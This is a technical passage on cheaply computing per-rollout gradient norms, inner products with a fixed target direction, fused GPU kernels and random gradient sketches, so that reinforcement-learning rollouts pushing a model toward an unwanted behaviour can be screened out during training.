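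### Similarities between two gradients

A veto aimed at a behaviour needs inner products, not lengths. The derivation of the ghost norm carries over if one set of rows comes from rollout 1 and the other from rollout 2:

$$\langle A_1^\top G_1,\;A_2^\top G_2\rangle = \sum_{s=1}^{T_1}\sum_{t=1}^{T_2} (a_{1,s}\cdot a_{2,t})\,(g_{1,s}\cdot g_{2,t})$$

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) call this the ghost dot-product in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, which measures how much each training text contributes to a model's performance. The measure is based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members. To a first approximation, a text's share at each training step is its TracIn score for the loss on a validation example.

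To compute it, they add the validation example to the training batch. One backward pass then yields A and G for all the examples, and the software combines each training example's matrices with those of the validation example. It reuses the training examples' matrices to form the weight update, which excludes the validation example. For a veto, the added example could be a transcript of the unwanted behaviour. Its gradient would be the target direction, and the update would multiply that gradient by zero so that the model would not learn from the transcript.

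On GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, training with these scores took about as long as ordinary training and was more than 30 times faster than training that computed each gradient separately. The first-order formula predicted the change in validation loss at a single step with a relative error below 10%.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which averages gradients over many steps and divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A rollout whose gradient lies mostly in weights with small recent gradients therefore has more effect than the plain inner product indicates. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*) measured the error by applying real one-step Adam updates. The true effects had a correlation of 0.84 with the plain scores and above 0.99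 with scores that account for Adam.

They also report almost no correlation, about 0.06, between the values of the same examples in a model trained with plain gradient descent and in one trained with Adam. Because that comparison involves two different training histories, the figure of 0.84 is more relevant to a screen, which scores rollouts within one run.

Adam's division acts on each weight separately, so the Adam-adjusted gradient no longer splits into A and G. Ding and colleagues restore the split with a linear approximation, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones. They timed it on GPT-2 small, with batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens:

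| Method | Texts per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam training | 92.4 | 5,179 MB |
| Scores from A and G | 87.9 | 5,180 MB |
| Separate gradient for each text | 25.6 | 12,965 MB |

### A target fixed in advance

Adding a target example to the batch has a drawback when training splits the batch into microbatches, because the example has to go through the model again with each one. The developer can instead compute the target's gradient once per step and store it. Let V be the part of the target direction that belongs to one layer, a matrix with d rows and p columns like the layer's weights. Rearranging the inner product gives

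$$\langle A^\top G,\,V\rangle = \operatorname{tr}(G^\top A V) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{p} (AV)_{tk}\,G_{tk}$$

The software sends the layer's inputs through V as if V were the weight matrix, multiplies the result by G entry by entry and adds everything up. No term grows with T². In the worked example, let V have a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, so that the answer should be the top right entry of the gradient, which is 1:

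$$AV=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0\cdot2+1\cdot0+0\cdot0+1\cdot1=1$$

AᵀG is the gradient of the loss, so its sign has to be reversed to tell whether a rollout pushes the weights towards V.

The formula suits the way training software handles rollouts. All the rollouts in a microbatch share one V, so the hardware can do the first step as a single large multiplication. Each token contributes its own row to the sum, so if the software packs several rollouts into one sequence, it only has to add up the rows that belong to each rollout. With the ghost dot-product, it would have to pick out the right blocks of the T-by-T matrices.

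Whether to store V depends on how much text defines the target. The ghost dot-product takes 2TM(d+p) operations for a rollout of T tokens and target examples with M tokens in total, while the fixed target takes 2Tdp. For a layer of 4,096 by 14,336, the fixed target takes fewer operations once the target examples exceed about 3,200 tokens, which a handful of reasoning transcripts would do.

With a fixed target V, an approximate correction for Adam also takes almost no extra compute. The correction divides each entry of a rollout's gradient by Adam's scale for that weight before taking the inner product with V. Dividing the entries of V instead gives the same number, so the software can rescale V once per step. The correction is approximate because it treats Adam's scales as fixed, although each rollout changes them slightly. It follows from the algebra but is not a tested method.

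The next table compares the methods for one layer by the number of matrix products each needs, where one product takes 2BTdp operations. The first four rows follow the steps that Bu and colleagues list. Their summary lists four products for fast gradient clipping, but the steps add up to five. The last two rows are calculations.

| Method | Backward passes | Matrix products | Temporary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
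| Ordinary training | 1 | 3 | None |
| Fast gradient clipping | 2 | 5 | Bdp |
| Ghost clipping | 2 | 5, plus ghost norms | 2BT² |
| Book-keeping | 1 | 3, plus ghost norms | 2BT² |
| Fixed target, two passes | 2 | 5 | BTp |
| Fixed target with book-keeping | 1 | 4 | BTp |

The memory column leaves out the target and the matrices that book-keeping stores. The two-pass rows assume that the second backward pass can reuse the activations from the forward pass. If the software has to score the whole batch before it sets the threshold, it also needs a second forward pass. A fixed target then takes six products, as many as the naive two-pass screen. Unlike the naive screen, it can still batch short rollouts and never needs room for a separate gradient per rollout.

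Even the best case in the last row adds a third to the arithmetic of training, far more than the 5% that Ding and colleagues measured. Their figure may be low partly because their model was small. At 92 texts per second, GPT-2 small used less than a quarter of the GPU's peak 16-bit speed, so the scoring could run partly on idle capacity. A large model that keeps its GPUs busy would leave less idle capacity for scoring. In the synchronous runs described earlier, where training took 7% to 22% of the step, a third more training time would lengthen the step by about 2% to 7%.

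### Scoring with forward passes only

The inner product of a rollout's gradient with V is also the rate at which its loss changes as the weights move along V:

$$\langle \nabla L_i, V\rangle = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,L_i(\theta+\varepsilon V)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate without a backward pass. Alongside every intermediate value, the software carries a second number that tracks how fast the value changes with ε. In a linear layer with inputs A, whose rates of change are Ȧ, the rule is

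$$Y = AW,\qquad \dot Y = \dot A W + A V$$

The first term carries forward the changes from earlier layers, and the second is the same AV as before. At the end of the network, the pass gives the rate of change of each token's log-probability. The software can apply advantages and length corrections afterwards.

Forward mode takes three matrix products per layer, the same number as a forward pass, a backward pass that computes only G, and the product with V combined. It uses less memory because the software can discard each layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them. A long rollout therefore needs little more memory than running the model on it without computing gradients. However, every operation in the network needs a forward-mode rule, including the specialised attention routines that training software relies on.

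Private training has already used such passes to estimate gradient norms. Ullah and colleagues describe DP-SGD-JL, a 2021 method that measures how fast each example's loss changes along *k* random directions and estimates the norm from those rates. It takes *k* + 1 forward passes and one backward pass. A screen with one target would need only one direction, V. The amount of computation given here for that screen is calculated from the chain rule, not measured.

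Two ordinary forward passes can approximate the same rate:

$$\langle \nabla L_i, V\rangle \approx \frac{L_i(\theta+\varepsilon V)-L_i(\theta-\varepsilon V)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The developer makes two copies of the model, moves one slightly towards the target and the other slightly away from it, and checks which copy assigns the rollout a higher probability. This takes two matrix products per layer and no differentiation. In principle, the software that generates rollouts could do it, since it already computes log-probabilities.

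The difficulty is numerical precision. Models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Near a typical weight of 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any nudge smaller than half that. With Adam and a learning rate of one millionth, one training step moves a weight by roughly 0.000001. A nudge large enough to survive rounding would be about 60 times larger than the step whose effect the score should predict.

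Storing the nudged weights in 32 bits avoids this but doubles the memory they use. Another option is to compute AW and εAV separately and add the results, but that raises the total to four products over the two passes, more than forward mode needs.

Rounding also affects the losses. If each loss carries an error of up to δ, and M bounds the loss's third derivative along V, then the estimate can be wrong by up to

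$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}+\frac{M\varepsilon^2}{6}$$

A smaller nudge magnifies the rounding error and a larger one adds error from the curvature of the loss, so the developer would have to find a workable ε by experiment and might need a different one for each target. In mixture-of-experts models, a nudge can also send a token to a different expert, which makes the loss jump. Forward mode has much less trouble with rounding because it computes the rate of change directly instead of subtracting two nearly equal losses.

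### Long rollouts

Researchers first developed these methods on texts of around 100 to 1,000 tokens, whereas reasoning rollouts can run to tens of thousands. For a layer of 4,096 by 14,336, the ghost norm uses less memory than the gradient only below about 5,400 tokens. It takes fewer operations only below about 3,200 tokens, because computing the two T-by-T matrices takes 2T²(d+p) operations and forming the gradient takes 2Tdp.

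| Storage for one 32,768-token rollout in this layer | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Ghost norm | 2.1 billion |
| Gradient of the layer | 59 million |
| Randomized clipping with *k* = 32 | 1.5 million |

At this length the ghost norm also takes about ten times as much arithmetic as forming the gradient. Its two matrices would take up 4.3 GB in 16-bit precision, unless the software computes them in small blocks without storing them whole. The layer's gradient takes up only 117 MB. For very long rollouts, the older approach of Lee and Kifer, which forms the gradient one layer at a time, is therefore better than the ghost norm.

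The fixed target has no T² term, but the matrix AV holds 470 million numbers at this length, eight times as many as the gradient. Since the score is a sum over tokens, the software can process the rollout in chunks of 1,024 tokens, storing 15 million numbers at a time.

Randomized clipping, the last row of the table, comes from Ullah and colleagues. It replaces the exact norm with an estimate. The software draws a random matrix P with p rows and only *k* columns, multiplies G by it, and then multiplies Aᵀ by the result:

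$$\lVert A^\top G\rVert^2 \approx \lVert A^\top (G P)\rVert^2$$

Multiplying in this order keeps every intermediate matrix narrow. The method is Hutchinson's estimator, which dates from 1989 and estimates the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries without computing the matrix. The estimate is correct on average, but its spread depends on the gradient's structure and is largest when the gradient is the product of a single column and a single row. In that case, the squared norm has a standard error of 25% with *k* = 32 random vectors. A refined version, Hutch++, first finds the directions in which the gradient is largest, measures those exactly and applies the random estimate to the rest.

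Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 4,096 tokens and compared the results with those of fast gradient clipping. With *k* = 32, peak memory fell by 15% to 40%, depending on the layer. Accuracy hardly changed. At the loosest privacy setting, the model classified 96.4% of news articles correctly, compared with 96.3% for exact clipping.

For the largest layer, 8,192 by 2,048, the reported saving in computation is a factor of two in the summary, but the detailed measurements show 98% fewer operations. The 98% figure matches the operation count for the norm calculation alone, which falls from dp to *k*(d+p) products per token. Hutch++ saved nearly as much memory and its errors were about a tenth as large, but it took almost three times as long on the largest layer.

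Such errors matter little for clipping, because a norm that is off by a tenth only slightly changes an example's weight. A veto based on direction is more sensitive to them. The same random projection can estimate the inner product of two gradients, but the error depends on their lengths, not on how similar they are. In the worst case for a single layer, *k* = 32 gives the cosine similarity a standard error of about 0.18. If all 224 linear layers of an 8-billion-parameter model contributed equally and had independent random matrices, the error for the whole network would fall to about 0.012. That might be small enough to detect strong similarities, but when the target is known beforehand, the exact product with V avoids the estimation error.

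### Shared weights

All the methods that compute norms layer by layer assume that each weight belongs to one layer only. Many small language models break this rule. They use a single matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into predictions of the next token, a design known as tied embeddings. The matrix's gradient is then the sum of two contributions, and its squared length is

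$$\lVert g_{\text{in}}+g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2=\lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2+2\,\langle g_{\text{in}},\,g_{\text{out}}\rangle$$

When two layers share a weight, summing their squared gradient norms separately omits the cross term between the two uses. If the uses contribute 3 and −2 to the weight's gradient, the true gradient is 1 and its square is 1, but the layer-by-layer sum is 9 + 4 = 13.

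El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, added the missing term by forming both contributions. Training DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters, then took 877 minutes, whereas ordinary per-example clipping took 110. When the model had two separate matrices instead, ghost clipping worked as intended and needed 4.7 GB of memory, compared with 14.3 GB for ordinary clipping.

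El Mais and colleagues know of no way to compute the missing term without forming the gradients. The ghost dot-product appears to offer one, because the term is an inner product of two contributions that each split into inputs and output gradients. Let *x* be the tokens of the rollout, *h* the vectors that enter the output layer, *e* the loss gradients at the input embeddings, and *u* the loss gradients at the output layer's predictions. Then

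$$\langle g_{\text{in}},\,g_{\text{out}}\rangle=\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t[x_s]\;(e_s\cdot h_t)$$

where the bracket picks out the entry of *u* for token *x*. The software could look up these entries as the backward pass leaves the output layer and keep them until it reaches the input. This is a derivation without a test, and it has the same T² cost as the ghost norm.

Tied weights cause no such trouble for a fixed target V. The inner product of a sum with V equals the sum of the inner products, so the layer-by-layer total is correct as long as both uses of the matrix are compared with the same V. Forward mode and the two-pass approximation also need no special treatment, because they perturb the shared weights directly. The ghost dot-product between two rollouts, however, must include the cross terms between each rollout's input contribution and the other's output contribution.

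## Forming each gradient briefly inside the GPU

Ghost methods scale poorly to long rollouts, and using a fixed target requires an extra matrix product in every layer. Ordinary training already does every multiplication needed for the separate gradients, but it sums the results across rollouts before each gradient can be examined. A GPU program can delay that sum by forming one rollout's gradient in small tiles, computing the required number from each tile, and then overwriting the tile with the next rollout's gradient.

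A GPU stores its data in a large main memory and does its arithmetic on data held in much smaller, faster memory inside each of its processors. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) gives figures for the H100, a common data-centre GPU. Its main memory has a speed of up to 3.35 TB per second. Each processor has up to 228 KB of shared memory, which is 5 to 10 times as fast as main memory, and 65,536 registers, which hold the values used in the arithmetic.

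A tile of 128 by 128 numbers takes 64 KB in 32-bit precision and fits on the chip, but the full gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs is too large, at 117 MB even in 16-bit precision. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a fused kernel carries out several operations in a row without sending intermediate results back to main memory.

Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, computed every example's gradient norm to estimate how noisy the gradients were and choose a batch size. Without fusion, taking the norms while forming the weight gradients added little arithmetic, but the software had to write each example's gradient to main memory. On eight H100s, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 40% of the hardware's peak arithmetic throughput with unfused norms for all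 layers. It reached 57% when a fused kernel took norms only in the normalization layers, which have very few weights. Each step therefore took about 40% longer with the unfused version. Gray and colleagues called a fused version for linear layers "a difficult undertaking" because the existing kernels for those layers are already highly tuned.

### Clipping inside one kernel

FlashDP, which Wang and colleagues built for differentially private training, handles linear layers. It is designed to load blocks of A and G onto the chip and multiply them to get a tile of each example's gradient. It then measures the norm, clips the tile, adds noise and sums over the examples. It writes only that sum back to main memory.

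The working code is less fused than the design. A program can't clip its tile until the programs for all the other tiles have contributed to the norm, and synchronizing them inside a kernel is impractical here. Wang and colleagues therefore split the work into several kernels, synchronize at the end of each one, and launch them for one example at a time. On-chip memory doesn't persist between kernels, so the software has to either keep the gradient in main memory after measuring it or recompute it for clipping.

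The table compares FlashDP with other private methods for training three sizes of GPT-2 on 80 GB A100 GPUs, with texts of 1,024 tokens and batches of 1 to 8. It gives the range of results as multiples of those from ordinary training and omits runs that ran out of memory.

| Method | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus (stores every gradient) | 1.19–1.61 | 0.32–0.69 |
| Ghost clipping | 0.88–0.95 | 0.20–0.66 |
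| Book-keeping | 1.00–1.33 | 0.54–0.70 |
| FlashDP | 1.00 | 0.64–0.89 |

FlashDP was the fastest private method in every test that ran, though ghost clipping used slightly less memory. FlashDP trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, split across four A100s, at 90% of the speed of ordinary training.

A screen can use only the first half of this method. FlashDP clips each layer separately, so it can finish a layer as soon as it has computed the example's norm for that layer. But a score for the whole rollout is not complete until the end of the backward pass, when most of the tiles have already been discarded.

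### Stopping at every example boundary

*ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) describes a fused kernel for a different purpose. ZEMA is an optimiser that takes larger steps on weights whose gradients are more consistent across the examples in a batch. For each weight, it divides the average gradient by its standard error, estimated from the spread of the examples' separate gradients.

Calculating the spread requires adding up each rollout's gradient over its tokens and then squaring the result. Suppose the tokens of one rollout contribute 3 and −1 to a weight's gradient, and the tokens of another contribute 1 and 1. Each rollout's gradient is 2, and the squares add up to 8. Squaring each token's contribution would give 12, and squaring the batch total would give 16. To get 8, the kernel must finish adding up one rollout's tokens before it starts on the next.

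An ordinary matrix product ignores these boundaries. The direct way to respect them is to write every example's gradient to main memory. ZEMA's kernel keeps them on the chip:

1. Give each program one tile of the layer's weight gradient, with two running totals, s₁ and s₂, set to zero.
2. For one example, multiply blocks of A and G and add up the products in a temporary tile P until the example's tokens run out.
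3. Add P to s₁ and the squares of its entries to s₂, then clear P and move on to the next example.
4. After the last example, write s₁ and s₂ to main memory.

The first total is the ordinary weight gradient, so this kernel replaces the usual product. It took 181 milliseconds per step, compared with 148 for the usual product, so it added a net 33 milliseconds. The main constraint is register space. Each program has to hold three 32-bit tiles at once, so the tiles must be smaller than in the usual product.

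Dadsetan and colleagues timed the method on a 162-million-parameter model using four L40S GPUs, with batches of 256 texts of 2,048 tokens each. They compared it with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, which appears twice because its speed varied between machines. Each ratio compares runs on the same machine.

| Version | Time per step | Relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, first machine | 2,109 ms | 1 |
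| ZEMA, gradients written out | 3,359 ms | 1.593 |
| AdamW, second machine | 2,091 ms | 1 |
| ZEMA, fused kernel and local pooling | 2,247 ms | 1.075 |
| The same, with overlapped communication | 2,188 ms | 1.046 |

The only complete training run with the fused kernel took 1.081 times as long as AdamW. It used an earlier version of the kernel, which paused 672 times per step to exchange data with the host computer and included a feature that was later removed. The final version was timed per step but not over a full run.

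The 4.6% figure is probably low for a screen of a large model. ZEMA covered only 84.9 million of the 162 million weights and left the rest to AdamW, and the products that its kernel replaced had taken only 7% of the step. Weight gradients account for a third of the operations in training, and the kernel took 22% longer than the product it replaced. The same slowdown on a third of training time would add about 7%, before any communication.

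### Pooling and communication

Each of the four GPUs holds 64 of the 256 examples. To measure their spread around the average of the whole batch, the GPUs have to communicate three times in sequence. They add up their averages, agree on a common numerical scale, and then add up the squared deviations. Dadsetan and colleagues shortened this by splitting the spread into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}(g_i-\bar g)^2=\sum_{w=1}^{W}\sum_{i\in w}(g_i-\bar g_w)^2+\frac{B}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}(\bar g_w-\bar g)^2$$

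Here *W* is the number of GPUs, and ḡ_w is the average on GPU *w*. ZEMA keeps the first part, which each GPU can compute alone, and drops the second. To compensate, it divides by 252 (B − W) instead of 255 (B − 1). The relative error of the estimated standard error rises only from 4.43% to 4.45%. The GPUs then need two sums, and neither has to wait for the other.

This works only if the software assigns examples to GPUs at random. If it sorted texts by length, for example, the averages on different GPUs could differ systematically, and the estimate would be too low.

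Local pooling also lets the GPUs overlap communication with computation. The backward pass finishes the last layers first, so the GPUs can exchange those layers' totals while they compute the earlier layers. This saved 59 milliseconds per step. All the GPUs must group the layers identically; otherwise their messages won't match and they will wait forever.

Even so, ZEMA sends 988 MB per step where AdamW sends 649 MB, or 1.52 times as much. Dadsetan and colleagues describe this as the minimum for their statistic, because no GPU can reconstruct the spread from gradients that the others have already summed. The byte counts match 4 bytes per model weight plus another 4 per weight that ZEMA covers, so the ratio rises with coverage and would reach 2 if ZEMA covered every weight.

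### From a spread to a score

ZEMA's output has one number per weight, summed over the examples. A screen needs one number per rollout, summed over the weights, and nobody can recover it from s₁ and s₂. But in step 3 of the kernel, P briefly holds one rollout's own gradient for that tile. The program could take the rollout's squared norm and its inner product with a target direction V at that point, by adding up over all tiles:

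$$\lVert A_i^\top G_i\rVert^2=\sum_{\text{tiles}}\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}^2,\qquad \langle A_i^\top G_i,V\rangle=\sum_{\text{tiles}}\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}V_{jk}$$

This is an inference from the two published designs, and neither team tested it. In the worked example from the previous section, the gradient had columns (2, 0) and (1, 1), and V was zero except for a 1 in its top right corner. If each column is a tile, the first contributes 4 to the squared norm and 0 to the inner product. The second contributes 2 and 1, so the totals are 6 and 1, as before.

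Many programs would have to add to the same rollout's total without overwriting one another. FlashDP already does this for norms. Each group of threads reduces its tile to one number and adds it to the total with an atomic operation, which the hardware completes without interruption.

This would remove most of the fixed-target method's extra arithmetic, because multiplying a finished gradient by V takes 2dp operations per layer instead of 2Tdp. The program would have to hold P, s₁ and a tile of V, the same number of tiles as in ZEMA, and each further target would need another tile. ZEMA's extra traffic would disappear, because the GPUs would exchange 4 bytes for each score of each rollout instead of a second number for every weight. Rollouts vary in length, unlike ZEMA's texts, so the kernel would need a list of where each one ends.

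Rejecting a rollout is still a problem, because the total, s₁, already includes every rollout's gradient by the time the scores are complete. A second backward pass over the accepted rollouts would solve this but repeat most of the work. When few rollouts fail, the software could instead recompute only their gradients and subtract them from the total before the optimiser uses it. If one rollout in a thousand failed, this would add about 0.1% to the arithmetic. The developer could also set the threshold after seeing the whole batch's scores. This method is also untested, and the total would need enough precision for the subtraction to leave only a negligible trace of the rejected rollouts.

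### When a fused kernel is worth writing

A fused kernel saves the traffic of storing the separate gradients, but it still has to read A and G. Dadsetan and colleagues compare the sizes of the two:

$$r=\frac{B\,dp}{B\,T(d+p)}=\frac{dp}{T(d+p)}$$

A high ratio favours the fused kernel. For the 4,096 by 14,336 layer, the two sizes are equal at about 3,200 tokens. The next table shows a short and a long case for that layer on an H100. It assumes 16-bit storage, the top memory speed that Zehnder gives, and 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to the GPU's peak.

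| | 64 rollouts of 200 tokens | 1 rollout of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A and G | 0.47 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Separate gradients | 7.5 GB | 0.12 GB |
| Ratio r | 16 | 0.10 |
| Time to multiply A and G | 1.5 ms | 3.8 ms |
| Time to write the gradients and read them back | 4.5 ms | 0.07 ms |

For the short rollouts, moving the gradients takes three times as long as computing them, so a fused kernel could save most of the total time. For the long rollout, it would save about 2%. The software could compute the long rollout's gradient with the standard product, compare it with V and discard it before starting the next layer.

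Roulet and Agarwala (2025) note in *Per-example Gradients* that storing a gradient for every example in a transformer layer takes less memory than storing the layer's activations once the number of tokens per text exceeds the layer's width. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer with a variant of Adam that squares each example's gradient separately, using an automatic vectorising tool instead of a custom kernel. Peak memory hardly changed, although the program needed more operations.

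The ratio is only a rough guide because it leaves out arithmetic. ZEMA's kernel helped even though its layers had ratios of only 0.19 to 0.27. Each entry of a rollout's gradient takes 2T operations to compute and, in 16-bit precision, 4 bytes of memory traffic to write and read back. On an H100, the arithmetic and the traffic take equally long at about 600 tokens, whatever the layer's size. ZEMA's direct version moved more data because it read each stored gradient at least twice, which may explain why fusion helped at 2,048 tokens. A fused kernel would therefore help most with short answers, and standard matrix products could be enough for reasoning rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens.

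## Compressing gradients so that they can be kept and compared

A live veto against a known target doesn't need to store gradients. The software can form each rollout's gradient, take its inner product with the target and overwrite it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present a library that works this way during ordinary fine-tuning. It records A and G in the backward pass, scores the batch against a target gradient, and removes the contributions of low-scoring examples from the summed gradient before the optimiser uses it. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, dropping the lower-scoring half of every batch, separately for each layer, cut perplexity on the target task from 6.31 to 5.11. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text.)

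Other tasks need a record of the gradients after the backward pass. Grouping similar rollouts requires comparing each one with all the others, which for an 8-billion-parameter model would mean keeping all 8 TB of gradients from a 512-rollout step. A developer may also think of a target only after seeing the behaviour, when the gradients have already been discarded. An audit after training has the same problem with millions of rollouts. Compression also helps a live screen that has hundreds of targets, because each full target takes up 16 GB and its sketch only a few hundred kilobytes.

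### What a random projection preserves

The oldest way to shorten a gradient is to multiply it by a random matrix. Let R have k rows and one column per weight, with every entry +1 or −1 at random. The sketch of a gradient *g* is

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,R\,g$$

The inner product of two sketches equals the inner product of the two gradients when averaged over the random choice of R. This holds only if both sketches were made with the same R, so Liu and colleagues' library generates its random matrices from seeds that stay fixed across training steps and GPUs.

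By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, a k proportional to log(*n*)/ε² is enough to preserve the distance between every pair of *n* vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. This k doesn't depend on the number of weights in the model. With the constants from one standard version of the lemma, about 20,000 numbers per gradient would preserve all the squared distances among 5.3 million gradients to within 10%.

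A screen needs inner products, and these follow from distances:

$$\langle x,y\rangle=\tfrac12\left(\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-\lVert x-y\rVert^2\right)$$

A small relative error in the distance between two gradients can cause a much larger relative error in their inner product. Suppose two gradients have length 1 and an inner product of 0.01. Their squared distance is 1.98, and a 10% error in that alone shifts the computed inner product by 0.099, about ten times its true value.

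Typical errors are smaller than the lemma's worst case. For two nearly unrelated gradients, the cosine similarity of their sketches has a standard error of about 1/√k. The last column of the table shows how many unrelated rollouts, out of 5.3 million, would score above 0.02 through noise alone, calculated from this standard error and assuming that the errors are normally distributed and the true cosines are all zero.

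| Sketch size k | Standard error of the cosine | Unrelated rollouts scoring above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 2.2 million |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 1.4 million |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 530,000 |
| 65,536 | 0.004 | About 1 |

With a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.02, even the largest sketch would flag about 28,000 unrelated rollouts. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, sketched gradients from GRPO training using 65,536 numbers per sketch, because the noise with 128 would have been comparable to the signal.

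The lemma does not guarantee that the full gradient contains a detectable signal. If a behaviour occupies a dozen tokens of a 4,000-token rollout, the cosine between the full gradient and the target may already be close to zero, and sketching can only add noise to that cosine.

The lemma also doesn't cover gradients that are reweighted after projection. Many attribution methods use influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if one example were removed. These functions multiply each gradient by the inverse of a very large curvature matrix. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) points out that applying a compressed version of that matrix to compressed gradients introduces errors that the lemma doesn't bound.

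Adam causes a similar problem because it rescales each weight separately, while a random projection mixes the weights together. The software therefore has to apply Adam's rule before it projects, as Liu and colleagues note. A developer who has stored only plain sketches could still apply the approximate correction described earlier to the target before projecting it. But this requires Adam's scales from the step at which the rollout was used, which take up as much space as the model.

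### Sketching the whole gradient

For an 8-billion-parameter model and 65,536 outputs, R would have 5 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up about a petabyte in 16-bit precision. *Select or Project?* (2026) avoids storing this matrix by projecting each component of the model separately, with its own smaller random matrix, and joining the results. Projecting separately also saves arithmetic, because each component gets only a share of the outputs, in proportion to its size. By calculation, the separate projections take less than a tenth as many operations as the forward and backward pass on a 4,000-token rollout.

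TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, needs even less arithmetic. Its software uses a fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, which flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, mixes the entries through a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, and samples the result. The operation count grows as N log N instead of kN. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is well under 1% of the arithmetic in the same forward and backward pass.

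CountSketch, a 2002 method designed for counting frequent items in data streams, is simpler still. A hash function assigns each weight to one of k buckets and gives it a random sign, and the software adds the signed gradient entries in each bucket. This takes one addition per weight and needs no matrix, because the hash function computes the bucket and sign from the weight's position.

The small layer in the earlier worked example had a gradient with entries 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the target V picked out the second. Suppose the hash function puts the first and last entries in one bucket and the middle two in another, with signs +, −, +, −. The sketches are then

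$$(2-1,\;-1+0)=(1,-1)\quad\text{for the gradient},\qquad (0,-1)\quad\text{for }V$$

and their inner product is 1, the correct answer. If the third entry had been 5 instead of 0, it would have collided with the second, and the answer would have been −4. Such errors cancel on average because the signs are random, and with 65,536 buckets each collision involves only a small part of the gradient.

Hu and colleagues compared the three approaches on a digit classifier with 110,000 weights, compressing each example's gradient to 8,192 numbers. Dense projection took 10.8 seconds, TRAK's transform took 2.4, and a sparse projection similar to CountSketch took 0.5. All three were about equally accurate, with linear datamodeling scores between 0.43 and 0.44. This score is the correlation between a method's predictions and the actual outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. The main difficulty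 with sparse projection on a GPU is that many threads add to the same bucket at once, so Hu and colleagues wrote a kernel that reduces these conflicts.

These sketches are linear, so the sketch of a sum is the sum of the sketches. The software can therefore add up a rollout's sketch layer by layer, or tile by tile inside a fused kernel, without holding the whole gradient. It can also store the sketch without the advantage and multiply by the advantage later. Covering all the weights matters more than the choice of hash function. Nautiyal adopted CountSketch because an earlier version, which kept only the first 65,536 weights, left out the tokens that carried the behaviour.

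### Projecting the two sides of a layer

Every method so far needs the gradient, or at least a tile of it, before it can compress anything. LoGRA, introduced in 2024, compresses A and G first. It uses one random matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its output gradients:

$$R_A^{\top}(A^{\top}G)\,R_G=(A R_A)^{\top}(G R_G)$$

The left side is a projection of the gradient, and the right side is a way to compute it without forming the gradient. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, random matrices with 128 columns each reduce the gradient from 59 million numbers to a 128 by 128 matrix of 16,384. The two random matrices together have 2.4 million entries, while a single dense projection to the same size would need nearly a trillion.

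By calculation, the projection takes about 4% as many operations as forming the layer's gradient, or about 1.4% of the layer's training arithmetic. The resulting sketch can be used with any target. An exact inner product with a single fixed target requires an extra matrix product, which adds 33% to the layer's training arithmetic.

The two-sided projection takes less computation than a dense one, but its worst-case error is larger. Suppose two rollouts have the same output gradients at a layer but unrelated inputs, so that the true cosine is 0. A dense projection to 16,384 numbers would have an error of about 0.008. The two-sided projection would have an error of about 0.09, because only its 128 input-side columns can separate the two rollouts. If 224 layers contributed equally and had independent random matrices, the error for the whole network would fall to about 0.006. Averaging over layers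 would help much less for a behaviour that affects only a few of them.

Liu and colleagues timed this kind of projection on models of up to 110 billion parameters, with 64 columns on each side and texts of 512 tokens. Four H200 GPUs processed 186 texts per second for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.9 for the largest model. At the slower speed, 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens would take almost ten minutes, but most of that time would presumably go to forward and backward passes that a training run performs anyway. The library can also record gradients from an unmodified GRPO training program, though the throughput and accuracy figures were measured on fixed collections of text.

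It is best to multiply the projected matrices A and G together and store only the product, because after projection to 128 columns each, the product takes less space than the two matrices for any rollout longer than 64 tokens. Without projection, that threshold is about 3,200 tokens.

### Looking at only some of the weights

GraSS (Hu et al., 2025) keeps only the gradient entries for a small random subset of the weights, the same for every example, and applies a sparse projection to them. FactGraSS adapts this to linear layers. It picks a random subset of the columns of A and another of the columns of G, multiplies the two reduced matrices, and hashes the result into the final sketch.

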